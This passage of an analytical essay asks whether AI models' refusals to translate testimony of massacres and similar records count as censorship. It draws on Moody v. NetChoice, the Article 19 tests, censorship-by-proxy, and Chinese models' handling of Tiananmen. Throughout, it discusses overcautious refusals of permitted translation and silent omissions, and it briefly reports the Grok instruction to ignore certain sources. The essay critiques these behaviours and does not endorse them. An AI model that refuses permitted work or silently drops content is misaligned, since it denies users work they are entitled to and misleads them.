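But the historian may be a paying customer. If a refusal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the historian cancel a subscription worth $240 a year, refusing costs the developer 24 cents on average, and the developer does better to translate. This is an important difference from a website funded by advertising. Google decided to leave its adjustable filters off by default, as one would expect from a company that was losing customers to refusals, though it gave its models' inherent safety as the reason.

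Customers put pressure on developers only over failures they notice. A historian who cannot read the original will not cancel a subscription over a sentence that the model silently left out, so developers have a weaker commercial reason to find omissions than to find refusals.

There is little direct evidence about developers' motives. The Oversight Board thinks companies' worries about risk and liability probably helped shape the refusals it measured, but this is an informed guess, because the Board could test only what the models wrote. Fear of bad publicity would be a private form of the same problem, but it would also fall outside Balkin's definition because no state is making a threat.

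### A company's freedom to choose

A company can reply that it is free to decide what its product will write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted large platforms' moderation of posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices in selecting and arranging other people's speech, and that a government may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

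This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a law requiring models to translate all testimony. A government with the power to order a faithful account of a massacre could order an official one instead. The worry is practical in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Under such a policy, someone at the agency would have to decide which account of an event was undistorted. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, objects that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

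However, the reply does not show that a refusal isn't censorship, because *Moody* limits only what the government may do to the company. An editor who drops a story to please advertisers also acts within the law, but readers may still call that decision censorship.

It also fits accidental refusals badly. If OpenAI's published rules allow a translation but its model refuses, the refusal doesn't express OpenAI's editorial judgement, which was to allow it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in her *Moody* concurrence, asking whether a human being has made a protected choice when a platform leaves it to a large language model to decide what is hateful. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

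Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, expects First Amendment rights to mostly benefit digital companies when their interests conflict with their users'. If so, a historian whose AI model refuses to work on a deposition has little to gain from American courts and will do better by complaining to the developer or switching models.

### The same record elsewhere

Users can often switch easily to another model, as El Touny found after Copilot's refusal. This greatly reduces the harm of a refusal and is the best practical reason not to treat one as a catastrophe. Under Messina's definition, however, an attempt to suppress material is censorship even if people can find the material elsewhere. CBS, for example, censored a scene in its drama *The Good Fight* that was available elsewhere.

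How much an unintended refusal limits access depends on whether other models refuse the same pages. If three models each independently refuse a given page 10% of the time, the chance that all three refuse it is one in a thousand. If similar training makes them refuse the same pages, the chance could be close to one in ten. A person who switches apps may still be using the same model. The Oversight Board points out that many products run on the same few models, so a restriction in one model can affect every product built on it.

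The argument also assumes that people look elsewhere. An article in the German newspaper Politik & Kultur reports a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany. It found that 18.6% of US respondents and 12.7% of German respondents had used AI chatbots to get information about the Holocaust. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be a little over two percentage points.

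The figures support both sides. Fewer than one in five respondents in each country reported learning about the Holocaust from chatbots, so chatbots are far from the only route to the subject. But nearly one in five American adults would be tens of millions of people, enough for a common error to matter. The article does not give the share who relied on chatbots alone, which would be the most useful number here. It does note that a search engine sends people to other sites, whereas a chatbot supplies the answer itself, so users don't need to open the links that come with it.

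Pointing out that the record is available elsewhere is a good answer to complaints about refusals. But it is a poor answer when the complaint is about an omission, because a reader who does not notice a gap has no reason to look. It is also a poor answer for readers who cannot read the original language and have no access to a human translator.

### Mistakes that a company knows about

Blame depends partly on intent. A company whose filter was meant to stop threats but accidentally blocked a survivor's deposition has not wronged the survivor in the way that a government hiding its own massacre has. Calling both censors weakens the accusation. It may also lead people to look for someone to blame when they should be asking for a better filter.

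Intent is less useful for judging the result. In Clearer Thinking's *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022), Palmer argues that intentions are a poor guide to whether a particular kind of censorship is good or bad. A rule sincerely meant to spare readers distress can still do much more harm than good.

A company's intent can also change while its filter, and the refusals an outsider sees, stay the same. The company may not know that the filter blocks testimony until historians report it. If it then keeps the filter because a repair would be expensive, it has accepted a known side effect, which is worse than ignorance but still not an attempt to suppress anything. If it keeps the filter because translated accounts of massacres might bring bad publicity, it is suppressing the testimony to protect its own interests, which meets Messina's definition.

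Researchers have good reason to publish counts of what filters block. Once a count is published, the company can no longer claim it didn't know what its filters were blocking, although the count can't prove what the company intended before then.

### The Article 19 test

International human rights law offers a way to judge a restriction without first deciding whether to call it censorship. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests.

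- **Legality.** A law must provide for the restriction, and people must be able to find it and understand what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must actually serve its aim, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and not cost more than it protects.

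The treaty binds states and applies to companies only by extension, through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which say companies should respect human rights but are not a treaty. The Oversight Board uses the principles to judge Meta's decisions. It argues that AI developers have the same responsibility, including for harm to users of products that other firms build on their models.

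If a company's published policy can stand in for a law, mistakenly refusing to translate the deposition would fail the legality test. The historian could read the policy, see that it allowed translation, and still have no way to foresee the refusal. A published ban on all graphic descriptions would do better on this test because people would know about it.

The aim does not fit easily into the treaty's list. As with Orentlicher's principles, protecting other people's rights can justify shielding a witness, but it does not obviously justify shielding the reader, who asked for the document. A company could appeal to public health, but the studies of viewers offer little evidence that reading a page of testimony harms an adult.

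The refusal does worst on necessity, because less intrusive measures are easy to find. The model could show a warning that the page describes a mass shooting and continue only if the reader agrees. It could apply a stricter setting for children, or leave out the name of a living witness and mark the omission. The experiments on warnings found that they do little to reduce distress, but they leave the decision with the reader.

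The same test would allow some refusals. Public order is on the list, so a model might well pass if it declined to translate a terrorist group's current recruitment pamphlet for an anonymous user but summarised its claims.

One difficulty with applying the test to companies is that nobody expects a newspaper to prove that leaving out a photograph was necessary, and a small developer with many competitors is more like a newspaper than a state. The argument for holding a developer to the test is stronger when very many people depend on its model. Even then, the test is better for finding badly designed rules than for declaring that a company has broken international law.

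### Censorship-by-proxy

The Oversight Board has proposed the term "censorship-by-proxy" for cases in which a state's restrictions appear in a model's answers without anyone having shown how they got there. It found that models refused requests to criticise governments far more often when those governments punish such criticism, even though the requests came from Australia. The Board writes that this could amount to censorship-by-proxy whether or not anybody intended it. It gives the example of a group in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Their protest is legal, but a model may be less likely to help them with a flyer.

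The law professor Seth Kreimer introduced the Board's phrase, "censorship by proxy", in a 2006 article about governments that enlist internet companies to control what other people say. The Board uses the phrase without claiming that a government enlisted the companies, since it could not establish the cause. Calvert omits the Board's "could" and calls the findings censorship, but the Board's wording is safer because the cause, as Calvert agrees, is unresolved.

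A state's censorship may pass into a model without the developer's help. According to Noels and colleagues, Ahmed and Knockel reported in 2024 that even Western models avoided subjects banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, the form used on the mainland. The models did not do this when users wrote in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The likely explanation is that Chinese censors had deliberately removed those subjects from much of the simplified text that the models learned from, perhaps without the developers' knowledge.

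The term "censorship" therefore fits some blocked testimony but not the invented deposition. If a model translated accounts of shootings from everywhere except Xinjiang, a reader could reasonably suspect that it had learned China's restrictions. A model that refuses every graphic account of a shooting is not applying restrictions on anyone's behalf.

The Board wants developers to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country concerned. Since 2024, Meta has sent such notices when it removes a post at a government's request. AI developers could similarly disclose rules they have written and requests they have received, but they would have to discover a bias that a model picked up from its training text before they could tell users about it.

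### Chinese models and Tiananmen

Refusals by Chinese models contrast most clearly with accidental blocks. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and the authorities have suppressed discussion of it ever since. China's rules for generative AI services require them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". A developer in China that let its chatbot discuss the killings freely would take a serious legal risk. Blocking the topic to avoid that risk is a clear example of collateral censorship in Balkin's narrow sense.

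| | Violence rule that blocks testimony by accident | Rule that hides Tiananmen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | To prevent harm in general | To keep people from discussing the event |
| Pattern | Depends on graphic wording, and varies from one try to the next | Follows the subject, including questions with no violence in them |
| Disclosure | The policy is often public, but users seldom learn what blocked a page | The law is public in general terms |
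| Remedy | The developer can fix it, and extra context may help the user | The developer cannot safely fix it without the government's consent |
| What the user gets | No translation | No translation |

The differences in disclosure are smaller than they seem. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson credit DeepSeek with openly admitting its censorship. But when Noels and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model about Liu Xiaobo, who took part in the 1989 protests and later won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, it replied that it could not answer and that DeepSeek had created it "to be helpful and harmless". Nobody could tell this reply from an ordinary safety refusal by its wording. A user would have to ask about other people, or ask other models about Liu, to see that the subject caused the refusal.

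Openness would not make the censorship gentler. Palmer argues that censoring regimes usually want people to notice them. The Inquisition let Catholics keep Konrad Gesner's encyclopedia of animals, but ordered them to cross out the words "learned and excellent" wherever Gesner thanked a Protestant scholar. This removed no information about animals, but it repeatedly reminded readers who was in charge. An accidental refusal has no such purpose, though a user who does not know it is accidental may take it the same way.

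Deliberate suppression also happens outside China. In February 2025 users discovered that Elon Musk's company xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder blamed one employee, and the company quickly reversed the change, which it could do because no law required the instruction.

Outsiders can sometimes remove a restriction that the developer cannot. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so other companies can alter them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about Tiananmen and other subjects censored in China. Google and Anthropic keep the weights of Gemini and Claude private, so nobody outside those companies can retrain a model that refuses requests involving testimony. A historian who encounters an accidental refusal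 from one of these models has to wait for the developer to correct it.
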